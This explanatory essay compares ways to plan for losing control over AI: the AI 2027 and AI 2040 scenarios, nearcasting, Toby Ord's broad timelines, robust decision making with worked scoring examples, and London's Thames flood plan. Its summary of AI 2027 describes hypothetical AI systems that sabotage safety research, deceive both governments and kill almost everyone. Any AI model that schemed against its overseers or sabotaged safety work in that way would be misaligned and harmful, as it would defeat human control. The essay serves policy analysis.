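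Scenario scrutiny is deliberately a low bar. The project compares it to asking construction firms for a blueprint. A firm without one is easy to reject, but having one isn't enough to win the contract. Satisficing counts the futures in which a plan is good enough, whereas scenario scrutiny requires only one such future. But a story can also test something an RDM model may simply assume, such as that the managers in the Inland Empire study would always obey the rule.

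### The two endings of *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, AI systems come close to automating all programming early in 2027, and China steals the leading American model from its developer, OpenBrain. Within about a year, AI systems doing AI research produce superintelligence, AI far better than the best people at every intellectual task. OpenBrain's staff see signs that the systems are sabotaging safety research, and a former employee leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*. A committee of officials and executives then votes on whether to slow down.

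If the vote is to race on, the AI systems design successors that share their goals, and people hand them more and more of the economy and government. The United States and China eventually make a deal, not knowing that both countries' systems are working against them. In 2030 the AI kills almost everyone. In the other ending, the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design, which happens to work.

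Lifland puts the point of no return around the end of 2027, more than two years before the killing. Officials who waited for the signs of sabotage would have less than a year to respond. If a law took eighteen months to pass and enforce, they would have to start by the middle of 2026, before seeing any of those signs.

Lifland and his co-authors thought the race ending more likely. They wrote the other ending partly to find out which decisions separated success from disaster, and partly so that readers would not think them too sure of the outcome. They also tried to write a good ending that relied less on luck, with a slowdown long enough to solve the safety problems even if they proved hard. Lifland told AXRP that they could not make one realistic, because the geopolitical assumptions it needed were too hard to believe. A list of policy options might include a long slowdown with nothing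 to show this difficulty.

The failed attempt is useful evidence, but only of what a few people could imagine. In July 2026, most of the same people published a story with a ten-year slowdown. They managed it by assuming that the American government would do what they recommended.

### Planning for the near and the fast

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy, proposed a related approach called nearcasting. A nearcaster asks what people should do if AI powerful enough to transform the world arrived soon, in a world otherwise much like today's. Planners can then work in more detail, because they can start from existing companies, laws and safety techniques instead of guessing what will exist in 2045. Karnofsky imagined an AI company called Magma that expected to build such a system soon, and worked through how it might train and use the system safely.

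Planners also have less time to prepare for the near case, which is a reason to plan for it first. Similarly, Lifland thinks slower transitions to superintelligence are plausible but less pressing, because "we can do stuff about them later". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* adds that plans for demanding scenarios often produce tools that also work well in easier ones.

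That is probably true of contact lists, trained staff and tested shutdown procedures. It is less true of restrictions that give up many of AI's benefits, because they do so for nothing if control never erodes. The slow case may also be harder to deal with later. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people who put it off will have less influence when they return to it.

### How the authors describe their forecast

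*AI 2027* is a forecast, but its authors did not expect events to follow it closely. Lifland says they tried to choose the most likely answers to the big questions, such as how fast AI would improve, whether it would share human aims and how far governments would get involved. They then had to fill in details they knew were unlikely. For example, Lifland recalls giving the particular goals that the AI systems have in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

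Choosing the most likely event at every step would also have made the story too calm. Lifland gives the example of an extraordinary event that has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the likelier option will leave it out every time. Over three years, however, the chance of at least one such event is

1 − 0.97³⁶ ≈ 67%

A scenario that follows the most likely course each month therefore omits something that will probably happen. Lifland thinks the scenario should perhaps have included more strange events, although critics would then have singled them out.

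The year in the title has caused the most confusion. When *AI 2027* came out, its authors considered 2027 one of the likeliest years for AI to take off, but Kokotajlo's median was already 2028, meaning he thought AI was as likely as not to match top experts at virtually every intellectual task by then. By January 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), his median had moved to the end of 2030 and Lifland's from 2031 to 2035. Lifland made part of that change after the project corrected errors in its forecasting model, some of which outside critics had found.

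The dates have since moved slightly closer again. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI was progressing 70–90% as fast as in the story. The story's prediction of AI-assisted programming in early 2026 had been quite accurate. But China had not merged its AI projects into a single national effort, and public interest in AI, as measured by the authors' chosen survey, had not risen as they expected.

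Kokotajlo uses this comparison to forecast. He writes down a dated course of events, waits, checks whether the world is roughly following it and adjusts the speed. At 75% of the story's speed, AI would be able to replace human programmers at the leading companies by mid-2027, and at 60%, by early 2028. A detailed scenario can provide dozens of signposts, which a vaguer one could not, but they all belong to one course of events. If people were instead losing control through economic dependence on AI, the comparison might show only that progress was slower than expected, and planners could mistake that for good news.

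### From forecast to recommendation

The AI Futures Project calls its new scenario, *AI 2040*, "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without intervention, but the United States proposes a deal in 2029 and China accepts. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes the steps. Owners of large data centres declare their chips, the two countries inspect each other's sites, and everyone pauses the training of new models. Research resumes in 2030 in full public view. It pauses again in 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, and a careful move to superintelligence begins in 2040.

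The authors call this Plan A. They also sketch four other courses: sabotaging China's AI programme, using part of the leading company's advantage for safety, racing ahead, and shutting down frontier development. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of both scenarios, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that Plan A is meant as a minimum standard for other proposals. He wants anyone with a different proposal to say where it would lead, and voters to ask whether that outcome is at least as good.

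The project had said that a "policy playbook" would accompany the scenario. So far, its recommendations have appeared in more than a dozen supplements, an August 2026 set of tentative proposals for American regulation, and a one-page summary for policymakers in September. One of the August proposals would let companies automate AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. In testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, Kokotajlo suggested cutting the share of computing power that leading companies devote to AI research from about half to roughly 10%.

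These proposals partly correct the scenario. In *AI 2040*, Congress passes only minor laws before the deal with China. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August that he had some regrets about this order, because serious regulation at home would probably make a deal easier. Supporters of scenario scrutiny can count this as a success, since publishing the whole sequence made the weak point easy to see. But it is also a warning, because *AI 2040* took most of a year to write and still relied on an order of events that its authors doubted within a month.

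### Many unlikely steps

A detailed story can be persuasive because each step seems to follow from the last. But if a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about an 11% chance of coming true (0.8¹⁰). People also tend to judge an event more likely once they have imagined it vividly. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this as a risk of its own method.

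The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replies, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, that whatever happens will include some unlikely events, so a scenario without any would be even less realistic. That is a good defence of using *AI 2027* to test safety plans. Suppose a plan fails in the story because a rival is two months behind. It would probably also fail if the rival were three months behind or from a different country, so it hardly matters that the exact story won't come true.

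The defence works less well for *AI 2040*, because a recommended plan needs many of its steps to happen. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, at first felt that too many improbable things had to go right, but then concluded that the problem is very hard and that this was the best plan available. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, is more critical. *AI 2040* itself gives Plan A a 3–15% chance of happening, and its analysis gives the agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the 3–15% covers only adoption, the chance that the plan is adopted and holds up for a decade is about 2–8%.

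Friedman's main objection is that a stress test cannot assume the political change the policy depends on. Scenario scrutiny means checking whether every actor is following its incentives, but *AI 2040* exempts the American government from that check. Alexander openly says that America makes only good choices in the story, while other countries behave as they naturally would. The story can therefore show what might follow if Washington adopted the plan, including how China might try to cheat, but not that Washington would adopt it.

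Kokotajlo answers that it is still worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that will probably not listen. An unlikely plan can be the right one to aim for if the alternatives are much worse. Hamamoto reports that Lifland estimates a 72% chance of avoiding an AI takeover under Plan A and 25% under an all-out race. But this defense of the plan relies on comparing probabilities, which a scenario alone cannot provide.

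### When readers take the story for a prediction

Several newspapers, including the *Guardian* and the *Daily Mirror*, implied that *AI 2027* had been confident about the year. Some then compared the old most likely year with a new median, which made the forecast appear to have slipped further than it had. The AI Futures Project responded by adding a paragraph about its uncertainty to the scenario's foreword. Richard Ngo, who helped to critique drafts of *AI 2040*, complained that it is hard to tell which parts of that scenario are goals and which are there for realism. The project offers a supplement that separates them, though most people who hear about a scenario never read its supplements.

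Ngo suggested removing the dates so that people would discuss the content instead of the year 2040. Mowshowitz thinks that a story like this needs dates and that critics would mock one without them. For planners, the intervals between events matter more than the dates. They need to know, for example, that the warning comes eight months before the point of no return. Whether that happens in 2027 or 2031 only affects how soon they must start preparing. A writer could number the years from the first warning sign, although that would make it harder to include fixed events such as the 2028 presidential election.

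### Plans that fit only one plot

A plan written for one scenario may also depend on details that never occur. If OpenBrain is two months ahead of its rival, a six-week pause looks safe but a six-month pause looks reckless. With a one-year lead, both might be safe. Officials who rehearsed only the first case could reject the longer pause out of habit. Britain's pandemic planners had a similar problem when they prepared for influenza and then faced a different disease.

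The AI Futures Project regards this as perhaps the biggest risk of its approach. It says policies should also work in many other plausible worlds, and it intends to write more scenarios with different starting points. It has already changed the default date from 2027 to 2030. Lifland hoped other people would write rival scenarios, but found the results disappointing. The project's own scenarios are still similar in important ways. In both *AI 2027* and the default path in *AI 2040*, AI research speeds itself up until superintelligence arrives about a year after AI takes over programming. Neither scenario does much to test a plan designed to stop a slow loss of influence over several decades.

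### A handful of scenarios

Many governments and institutes compromise by writing a handful of scenarios. In 2025, RAND published eight futures for AGI, which differ mainly in how centralised AGI development is and which countries gain from it. The UK Government Office for Science has five, including "Take-off" and "Slow Burn". The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* describes five scenarios, each with two endings. In the "Plateau" scenario, AI reaches technical limits and settles into useful but narrow work.

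To build its set of scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, listed 25 factors that might shape the future of AI and kept nine, such as whether AI can automate AI research and whether countries sign a safety treaty. It treated each as a yes-or-no question, which gives 2⁹, or 512, combinations. It then discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into roughly ten types from which to develop the stories.

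A few judgments about which scenarios to discard can remove a large share of possible futures. The researchers ruled out an escalating race between the United States and China without automated AI research. They also set aside futures without automated research in which nobody knows how to make highly capable AI share its developers' goals, because they considered the danger lower there. Of the 512 combinations, 256 have no automated research, and these two rules, applied strictly, leave only 64 of those. The rules are reasonable if loss of control comes mainly from self-improving AI, but they remove many of the futures in which people lose control slowly and without self-improving AI.

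The final list also omits pace as a separate question. One of the original 25 factors was a jump from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in less than a month. The researchers left it out because they thought it mattered mainly by making misaligned AI more likely. For a response plan, however, such a jump would also determine whether there was time to respond.

A small set of futures can still be useful. In *AI Preparedness*, Janků, Bogerd and colleagues used the centre's five futures to choose twenty policy options for Europe, rating each for urgency, difficulty and political prospects as well as robustness. The recommendations include paying AI experts in government nearly as much as industry does. An official can remember five stories and argue about them with colleagues, which nobody could do with the 23,508 futures of the Colorado study. If a policy helps only when AI keeps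 improving quickly, the official will see that at once when checking it against "Plateau".

But a plan that works in all five stories may still fail often. If the stories were a random sample of plausible futures, a plan that fails in 30% of those futures would still work in all five stories 17% of the time (0.7⁵). This figure is only a rough guide, because the stories were chosen to be distinct, relevant and readable rather than at random.

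Five stories also cannot show where a plan stops working. If a plan fails in a story where control is lost in six months and succeeds in one where it takes five years, the planners learn only that the limit is somewhere in between. They could find it by keeping the second story's plot and shortening the timeline a few months at a time. This would take an afternoon with a spreadsheet and would show how much faster the response has to be.

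## The case for weighting futures by probability

Suppose the planners shorten the timeline in their spreadsheet and find that their plan fails whenever people lose control in less than nine months. They could pay for a faster response with money from something else, but whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely such a rapid loss is. Some researchers think planners should estimate that likelihood openly, even if the estimate is very rough. They think planners facing deep uncertainty should use a wide probability distribution, which spreads the chances over many outcomes, rather than give up probabilities.

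### Broad timelines

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, made this case in *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay for the research group Forethought. Ord thinks most people debating how long it will be before AI transforms the world should spread their probability over a broad range of dates, rather than take a side on whether that time is short or long.

Part of the argument rests on the fact that informed people from many fields still disagree about timing, although most have moved their predicted dates earlier as evidence has come in. When two equally good judges disagree, each should expect the other to be closer to the truth about half the time, so neither can reasonably dismiss the other's prediction.

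Forecasters are also less certain than their reputations suggest. Kokotajlo is one of the best-known advocates of short timelines. In the distribution that Ord describes, Kokotajlo considers 2028 the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gives only a 27% chance that this will happen by then. His median is 2030, and the central 80% of his distribution runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

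Ord also divides Kokotajlo's distribution by American presidential term, which gives a 28% chance that such AI arrives in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Officials who prepared only for the next term, because it is the most likely, would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one.

Ord's own distribution is broader, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of three to a hundred years. It covers the arrival of AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong aims and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

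The table lists other forecasts from Ord's essay. Dwarkesh Patel is a podcaster, and Ege Erdil co-founded Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Katja Grace led the survey, which covered thousands of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023.

| Forecaster | Event | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 2027 to after 2050 |
| Patel | AI learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does | 2032 | – |
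| Ord | AI could take over the world and doubles the rate of progress | 2038 | 3 to 100 years |
| Erdil | AI fully automates remote work | 2045 | – |
| Grace's survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | – | A few years to more than a century |

The forecasts are about different events, so some of their apparent disagreement is only about definitions. They also change over time. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, the average forecast of the time until artificial general intelligence fell from about fifty years to about five within a five-year period. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their median forecasts forward by about a year and a half for AI that matches top experts.

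In July 2026, Ord said in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, that Kokotajlo's 80% interval now ran from nine months to fourteen years. The end of the interval had moved from after 2050 to about 2040, but it was still nearly twenty times as far away as the start.

The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, doubted how much the width of these distributions proves. Forecasters who have modelled rapid progress in detail may add a long tail of later dates because they don't know what else might happen. The tail also combines cases that a planner would prepare for differently: AI might arrive late because it is hard to build, because governments restrict it, or because a war intervenes. Ord has a related worry that many forecasters estimate when companies could build such systems rather than when they will, which is what planners need to know.

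These forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive help planners estimate how long they have to prepare for loss of control, but they do not cover the pace *T*. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2038 could still think that people would lose control of it within weeks.

Ord's argument applies to pace too, since experts also disagree about that, but there is less to build a distribution from. Ord mentions one estimate by a colleague, Tom Davidson, who thinks AI that automates AI research would most likely produce about five years' progress in one year and then begin to level off. This estimate would cover only part of *T*, which also depends on how quickly people notice trouble and how much an AI system can do in the world.

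### Hedging and a shared portfolio

Ord describes two mistakes that officials make when they hear that nobody knows the date. Some feel free to assume any date they like, as long as an expert finds it credible. Others wait for the uncertainty to clear, which probably won't happen until only crude measures are left.

In the interview, Ord compares the problem to running a town beside a volcano that might erupt within a year or not for ten. A year is too short to build earthworks that would divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan. But if it makes only that plan and the eruption takes ten years, it will have wasted the time it had to build the earthworks.

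Ord recommends hedging against early arrival by giving it somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. He thinks most governments hedge far too little. People who already work on AI safety may hedge too much, and some seem to be betting on an early date.

Late arrival calls for different preparations because the world will have changed. Ord suggests that by 2035 American export controls might have helped China build a strong chip industry of its own, today's leading AI companies might have failed, and mass unemployment might have made voters want to restrict AI. A plan that depends on the present companies and politicians could be useless by then, while a treaty that looks impossible now might be possible. An RDM analyst would treat these as further uncertainties to vary.

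Ord wants people to think of their work as a shared portfolio, so that no one person has to prepare for every date. Some would try to achieve results within a year or two, while others would found research fields or work their way up in government.

Probabilities help to decide how much of each to include. Suppose a long project would do *k* times as much good as the best short one if it finished in time, and none if AI arrived first. If *h* is the chance that AI arrives first, the long project does more good on average when

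*k*(1 − *h*) > 1

Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 20%. On that estimate, a five-year project needs to do only 1.25 times as much good as a short one, if completed, to match it in expected value. If the chance were 50%, it would need to do twice as much. Ord thinks that founding an organisation or a field can easily do ten times as much good as a short project, so the longer project would often be the better choice even at 50%.

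The calculation leaves out other advantages of working on early dates. In a reply that Wiblin read out in the interview, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed that distributions should be broad but thought most people should still concentrate on short timelines. He argued that fewer people work on them, that they are more dangerous, and that preparing for an early date usually helps with a later one too. Greenblatt also estimated a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years.

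Ord accepted nearly all of this but replied that it does not apply to everyone. Someone with a good chance of reaching a senior government post by 2035 may do more good by staying on that path. This seems a fair answer for careers. A government with one emergency budget has less room to specialise, although it can still pay for both an evacuation plan and earthworks.

### Regret as a feeling and as a measure

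Ord also warned in July against choosing the plan that minimises regret instead of the one that does the most good. A writer who is three and a half years into a book when AI transforms the world would feel awful about the wasted effort. Ord suspects that people avoid long projects partly because they dread that feeling, and says no textbook on rationality recommends choosing plans that way.

RDM analysts use "regret" to mean a gap between scores, not a feeling, and the two can favor opposite choices. Suppose a short project does one unit of good whenever AI arrives, while a long one does ten units if AI arrives late and none if it arrives early. The long project's largest regret is one unit, if AI arrives early, while the short project's is nine, if AI arrives late. Minimax regret therefore picks the long project, the kind Ord thinks people wrongly avoid.

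But minimax regret ignores how likely each future is, so it would pick the long project even if AI were 95% likely to arrive early. At those odds, the project would do only half a unit of good on average (0.05 × 10). Someone who shares Ord's aim of doing the most good in expectation would therefore object to the formal rule as well.

### Adding weights to the invented example

In the example of the three invented plans for AI, the choice under minimax regret between the adaptive plan and strict limits depended on whether the planners included the abrupt future. If they use probabilities, they can include that future and decide how much it should count.

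Let *q* be the weight on the abrupt future, and share the rest equally among the other three. The adaptive plan averages 75 in those three futures and scores 15 in the abrupt one. Strict limits average 63 and score 60. Their expected scores are therefore

adaptive plan: 75(1 − *q*) + 15*q* = 75 − 60*q*

strict limits: 63(1 − *q*) + 60*q* = 63 − 3*q*

The adaptive plan is ahead when 75 − 60*q* is greater than 63 − 3*q*, which means that

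*q* < 12/57, or about 21%

The table gives expected scores for several values of *q*, including those for the adaptive plan with the tested emergency shutdown.

| Weight on the abrupt future | Light measures | Strict limits | Adaptive plan | Adaptive plan with shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70 | 63 | 75 | 73 |
| 10% | 63.5 | 62.7 | 69 | 68.2 |
| 20% | 57 | 62.4 | 63 | 63.4 |
| 25% | 53.8 | 62.3 | 60 | 61 |
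| 50% | 37.5 | 61.5 | 45 | 49 |

With the weights shared this way, light measures are never the best option. The shutdown is worth having only if *q* is above about 17%, and strict limits are better still once *q* passes 22%. Adding the shutdown reversed the choice between the adaptive plan and strict limits under minimax regret, but here it moves the break-even point by only one percentage point.

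The 21% also depends on how the planners share out the remaining weight. Compared with strict limits, the adaptive plan gains 31 points if control never erodes and 15 if it erodes slowly, but loses 10 if it erodes fast and 45 if it erodes abruptly. If those futures have weights *a*, *b*, *c* and *q*, the adaptive plan is ahead when

31*a* + 15*b* > 10*c* + 45*q*

Suppose an official assigns a 10% probability to no erosion, 30% to slow erosion, 50% to fast erosion and 10% to an abrupt loss of control. They should choose strict limits, by 65.9 to 64, even though they think an abrupt loss of control is fairly unlikely. So the planners can't decide by considering the abrupt future alone.

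### Why not use the best guess?

The philosopher John Broome argues that climate policymakers should make their best guess at the probabilities, then choose the plan with the highest expected value. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) considered whether RDM offers a better rule. They thought the method was too new to have a useful record on long-term policy, so they examined the arguments for it.

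The main argument for a robust plan is that the best guess may be badly wrong. A plan can be the best choice under one set of probabilities and disastrous under another that the evidence does not rule out. In the invented example, an official whose best guess for *q* is 5% would choose the adaptive plan. If 40% turned out to be the better estimate, that plan's expected score would be 51, compared with 61.8 for strict limits. The expected score of strict limits stays between 60 and 63 whatever *q* is.

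One response is to keep a set of probability distributions and look for a plan that suits the whole set. Philosophers sometimes picture the set as a committee whose members each hold one of the distributions. It is hard to decide how the committee should vote. If a plan is acceptable whenever at least one member likes it best, the committee will accept almost anything. If the committee judges each plan only by the lowest expected score any member gives it, the most pessimistic member decides and the moderate members have no influence.

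Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that robustness appeals to people because it takes into account all the probability distributions under consideration. A robust plan does acceptably under more of them than its rivals do.

### Are the probabilities still there?

To say that a plan does well on "more" of the distributions, someone has to measure how much of the set each group of distributions makes up. That looks very much like assigning probabilities to the probabilities, which RDM's supporters wanted to avoid.

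Leonard Savage, the statistician behind minimax regret, pointed out that assigning probabilities to the possible values of *q* reduces all the uncertainty about *q* to a single number. Suppose three forecasters put *q* at 5%, 20% and 50%, and an official thinks each is equally likely to be right. The official's own probability is then the average, 25%.

The official's two ways of choosing give different answers. Two of the three forecasts are below the break-even point of 21%, so counting forecasts favours the adaptive plan by two to one. But the average forecast is 25%, which is above that point, so expected value favours strict limits. Counting ignores how far ahead or behind the adaptive plan is, which is less than a point ahead at 20% and further behind at 50%.

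Mogensen and Thorstad offer RDM's supporters a possible reply. Some philosophers think that when evidence is thin, no single probability distribution is correct, and we should keep the whole set of distributions instead of choosing one. On that view, it makes no sense to ask which distribution in the set is true, and measuring the set does not amount to assigning probabilities. But writers on RDM often describe probabilities as *unknown*, which suggests that a correct distribution exists and nobody has found it.

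This defence is also unavailable when analysts count futures, which is what they usually do, because exactly one future will come true. If plan *p* reaches the pass mark in *N*(*p*) of *n* futures, then

*N*(*p*)/*n* = the plan's chance of passing, if all *n* futures are equally likely

Jonathan Rosenhead, Martin Elton and Shiv Gupta pointed this out about their own measure of robustness in 1972. Analysts can say, no doubt sincerely, that they don't believe the futures are equally likely, but they will still rank the plans exactly as someone would who did believe it and cared only about whether a plan passes. Treating the four futures in the invented example alike gives the abrupt one a weight of 25%, and no one has argued for that figure.

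### Why settle for good enough?

RDM's supporters often recommend satisficing and cite Herbert Simon, the economist who popularised it. His argument was about searching. Someone selling a house, for example, sees one offer at a time, and it may be sensible to accept the first that is good enough, because waiting has a cost. RDM does include a search for new plans, but at the end people compare the plans side by side, so Simon's reason for stopping early no longer applies.

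Michael Slote defended satisficing even when a better option is available. In his example, a dying man in a fairy tale may wish for his family to be comfortably off, although he could have wished for them to be richer. Many philosophers find this hard to accept. Applied to policy, it might allow a government to choose a plan that passes in enough futures even though another plan does better in every future. Mogensen and Thorstad think a government could easily avoid this by using the pass mark to narrow the list of plans, then discarding any plan that another beats in every future.

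They find a better argument for satisficing in voting theory. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a climate policy that combines taxes with subsidies, and 40% prefer taxes alone. The combined policy wins. But if the ballot offers two versions of it, one with larger subsidies, its supporters may split evenly between them, and taxes alone win with 40% against 30% for each version. Under approval voting, people vote for every option they find acceptable, so most supporters of one version would also vote for the other, and a combined policy would still win.

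Satisficing is like approval voting with futures or distributions as the voters, while choosing the plan that ranks first most often is like an ordinary election. In the invented example, light measures rank first in two futures, strict limits in two, and the adaptive plan in none, so a rule that counted first places could never choose the adaptive plan.

This is a good reason to prefer counting passes to counting wins, but a weaker reason to prefer satisficing to every other method, as Mogensen and Thorstad acknowledge, because other voting methods don't need a pass mark. Weighted averages don't need one either, and they use the size of each gain and loss, whereas under a pass mark of 50, scores of 49 and 5 count as the same failure.

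### An option that nobody would choose

The voting argument works against RDM when plans are judged by regret. A plan's regret depends on the best score available in each future, so adding another plan to the list can change it. The argument doesn't work when a plan passes by reaching a fixed score, because adding another plan cannot affect whether it passes.

Suppose a fourth plan, "do nothing", is added to the three invented ones and scores 100, 30, 10 and 0 in the four futures. It does slightly better than light measures if control never erodes and comes last in each of the other futures. The table shows each plan's regret after the addition.

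| Plan | No erosion | Slow | Fast | Abrupt | Largest regret before | Largest regret now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 55 | 60 | 60 | – | 60 |
| Light measures | 5 | 0 | 40 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Strict limits | 46 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 41 | 46 |
| Adaptive plan | 15 | 5 | 10 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

Adding "do nothing" as an option switches the minimax regret choice from strict limits to the adaptive plan, although neither plan's scores have changed. The adaptive plan's maximum regret is now 45, compared with 46 for strict limits. "Do nothing" has the largest maximum regret of all, so the rule would not select it. It affects the result only by raising the best score in the first future from 95 to 100, which adds five points to the regret of strict limits there.

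Counting the futures in which regret stays within a limit has the same problem. With a limit of 10, the adaptive plan originally passes in three futures and each of its rivals in two. After the addition, its regret in the future where control never erodes rises from 10 to 15, so it too passes in only two. Expected scores and fixed pass marks don't change.

Anyone who can add options to the list can therefore influence the choice, perhaps without meaning to. There is no natural list, because planners can divide one policy into as many versions as they like. They could agree on the list before calculating anything, but one of RDM's strengths is that it encourages people to invent new plans as they go.

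In 2003, Lempert, Popper and Bankes defended regret as a measure by observing that decision-makers want strategies that will not look foolish afterwards compared with the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad think this matters much less than keeping irrelevant options from affecting the choice. The desire not to look foolish is also close to the fear of feeling like a chump that Ord warns against, so his objection applies to this defence of regret.

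Catastrophic risks give planners a separate reason to use a fixed standard. In a future where every plan leads to disaster, no plan has any regret, because nothing better was available. Mogensen and Thorstad give the example of a runaway greenhouse effect that makes the Earth uninhabitable, which would be a catastrophe even if people could no longer prevent it. The same is true of a permanent loss of control. Zero regret in the abrupt future might mean that the planners had prepared perfectly, or that they had not thought of a plan that would work.

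### Probabilities at the end

RDM's developers answer much of this by saying that RDM reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for people to consider and "does not determine the best strategy". Hidden weights matter little if an analyst uses the runs only to find where a plan fails.

That answer works less well when analysts rank plans by the share of futures in which they succeed, as the Bureau of Reclamation did in its 2026 draft for the Colorado River, or rank capabilities by the share of scenarios they help with, as Mengesha and colleagues did.

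The developers also use probabilities, but at the end of the analysis, to ask how likely a failure would have to be to change the choice. According to Mogensen and Thorstad, Robalino and Lempert presented their carbon tax results this way. One axis of their chart was the probability that climate change would do great damage, and the other was the probability that new technologies would spread in ways that simple economic models leave out. Taxes with subsidies did better than taxes alone when both probabilities were moderate or high. Readers could find their own beliefs on the chart and see which policy did better.

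The 21% in the invented example is a calculation of this kind. An official who puts *q* at 2% and one who puts it at 15% can both support the adaptive plan without agreeing on which estimate is right. Supporters of probabilities can correctly point out that the officials still have to judge likelihoods, so the method only postpones the step it was supposed to avoid. But by then the officials know which likelihood they need and how precise it has to be. If their estimates range from 10% to 40%, the calculation won't settle the argument, but the officials will know from it that better evidence about abrupt loss of control is worth paying for.

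Ord's approach and RDM are therefore closer in practice than the dispute suggests. Both involve preparing for early and late dates at once, rather than planning for a single date. They differ in how they divide the money. Ord starts from probabilities and then leans somewhat towards the early dates. An RDM analyst would first find out what each preparation protects against, and ask for probabilities only where the choice depends on them.

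Either way, the result depends on the scores as well as the probabilities. Suppose the adaptive plan's 15 in the abrupt future represents a permanent loss of control, and the officials decide that 15 is far too high and change it to −500. If strict limits still score 60 there, the adaptive plan is better only when 12(1 − *q*) is greater than 560*q*, and the break-even point falls from 21% to about 2%. The three forecasters who put *q* at 5%, 20% and 50% would then all favour strict limits. They could stop arguing about the probability and ask whether strict limits would keep people in control if AI advanced that abruptly.

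## Whether the record in climate and defence planning carries over to AI

Evidence on whether robust and adaptive plans turn out better than other plans has to come from what happened after people used them, not from arguments about decision rules. The longest record comes from flood defence, where planners have monitored signposts for more than a decade. Military planning is more like planning for AI, because adversaries react to each other's plans, but there is much less evidence on how military plans of this kind turned out.

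### London's flood plan

The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river in east London, has protected the city from storm tides since 1982. In 2012 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published Thames Estuary 2100, one of the first official plans to use adaptive pathways. The plan covers the barrier and the walls, embankments and smaller gates that work with it. Together they protect 1.42 million people.

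The planners fixed the heights to which they would raise the defences and left the dates open to revision. If the sea rises faster than expected, the agency brings the work forward. According to Carbon Brief's *Thames Barrier’s extraordinary year prompts government to reconsider long term flood plans* (2014), the existing system could cope with a rise of about half a metre, and further rounds of work would be due at about 1 metre and 1.5 metres.

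The agency also set a limit of 50 barrier closures a year on average, because frequent closures cost more, leave less time for maintenance and obstruct shipping. Over its first four decades the barrier closed about five times a year, but in 2013–14 it closed 50 times, and Boris Johnson, then mayor of London, called for a review of the city's flood plans. The agency replied that the limit was a long-run average. Carbon Brief's breakdown of the closures supports that reply. It attributed 38 of the 43 closures up to 18 February 2014 to river flooding after heavy rain and only five to the tide. The signpost rose mainly because of that winter's weather, so the rise is weak evidence of a change in sea level.

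The Environment Agency's ten-year monitoring review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), tracked ten indicators, from sea level to public attitudes. The sea at Southend had risen by 3.6 millimetres a year since 1990, compared with 1.4 millimetres a year since 1911. This was close to what the planners had assumed. Barrier closures showed no statistically significant increase. Although the long-run limit on closures was still far off, the agency changed the plan considerably in 2023 (Environment Agency, *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*).

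| | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | By 2065 | By 2050 |
| Raise defences downstream | By 2040 | By 2040 |
| Planning time for the downstream work | 5 years | 10–15 years |
| Decide what will succeed the present barrier | By 2050 | By 2040 |
| Have the successor in operation | By 2070 | By 2070 |

The agency brought the upstream work forward after raising its projection of sea-level rise and its estimate of today's spring tides. The other changes correct lead times that were too short, an error that closer monitoring of the sea would not have revealed. The agency now allows thirty years, instead of twenty, between choosing the barrier's successor and using it. Counting back from 2040, it now estimates that planning for the downstream work has to start between 2025 and 2030, instead of in 2035.

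The timetable may already be out of date. In August 2026 The Greenwich Wire (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that senior agency officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because it was closing more often than they had expected. They expected 50 closures a year by 2035. A new barrier would cost at least £20 billion and could take thirty years to build. If it takes that long, work should have started in 2020 to finish by 2050, or must start by 2030 to finish by 2060, so a decision in 2040 would be ten to twenty years late. On the record, the agency said only that it was assessing its options.

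Thirty years is believable, because the present Thames Barrier took almost that long. The flood that prompted it came in 1953. Deciding what to do took until 1974, when work began, and the gates were in use by 1982.

The plan's one clear benefit has been to keep the agency's options open. In 2012 the agency favoured either upgrading the barrier or building a new one further downstream, at Long Reach. By 2023 it had found that the costs and benefits of all the options were much closer together, and it could still consider the others because it had not committed itself. But a conventional plan with a review every ten years might have allowed the same correction, and keeping the options open will look like a mistake if the replacement comes too late.

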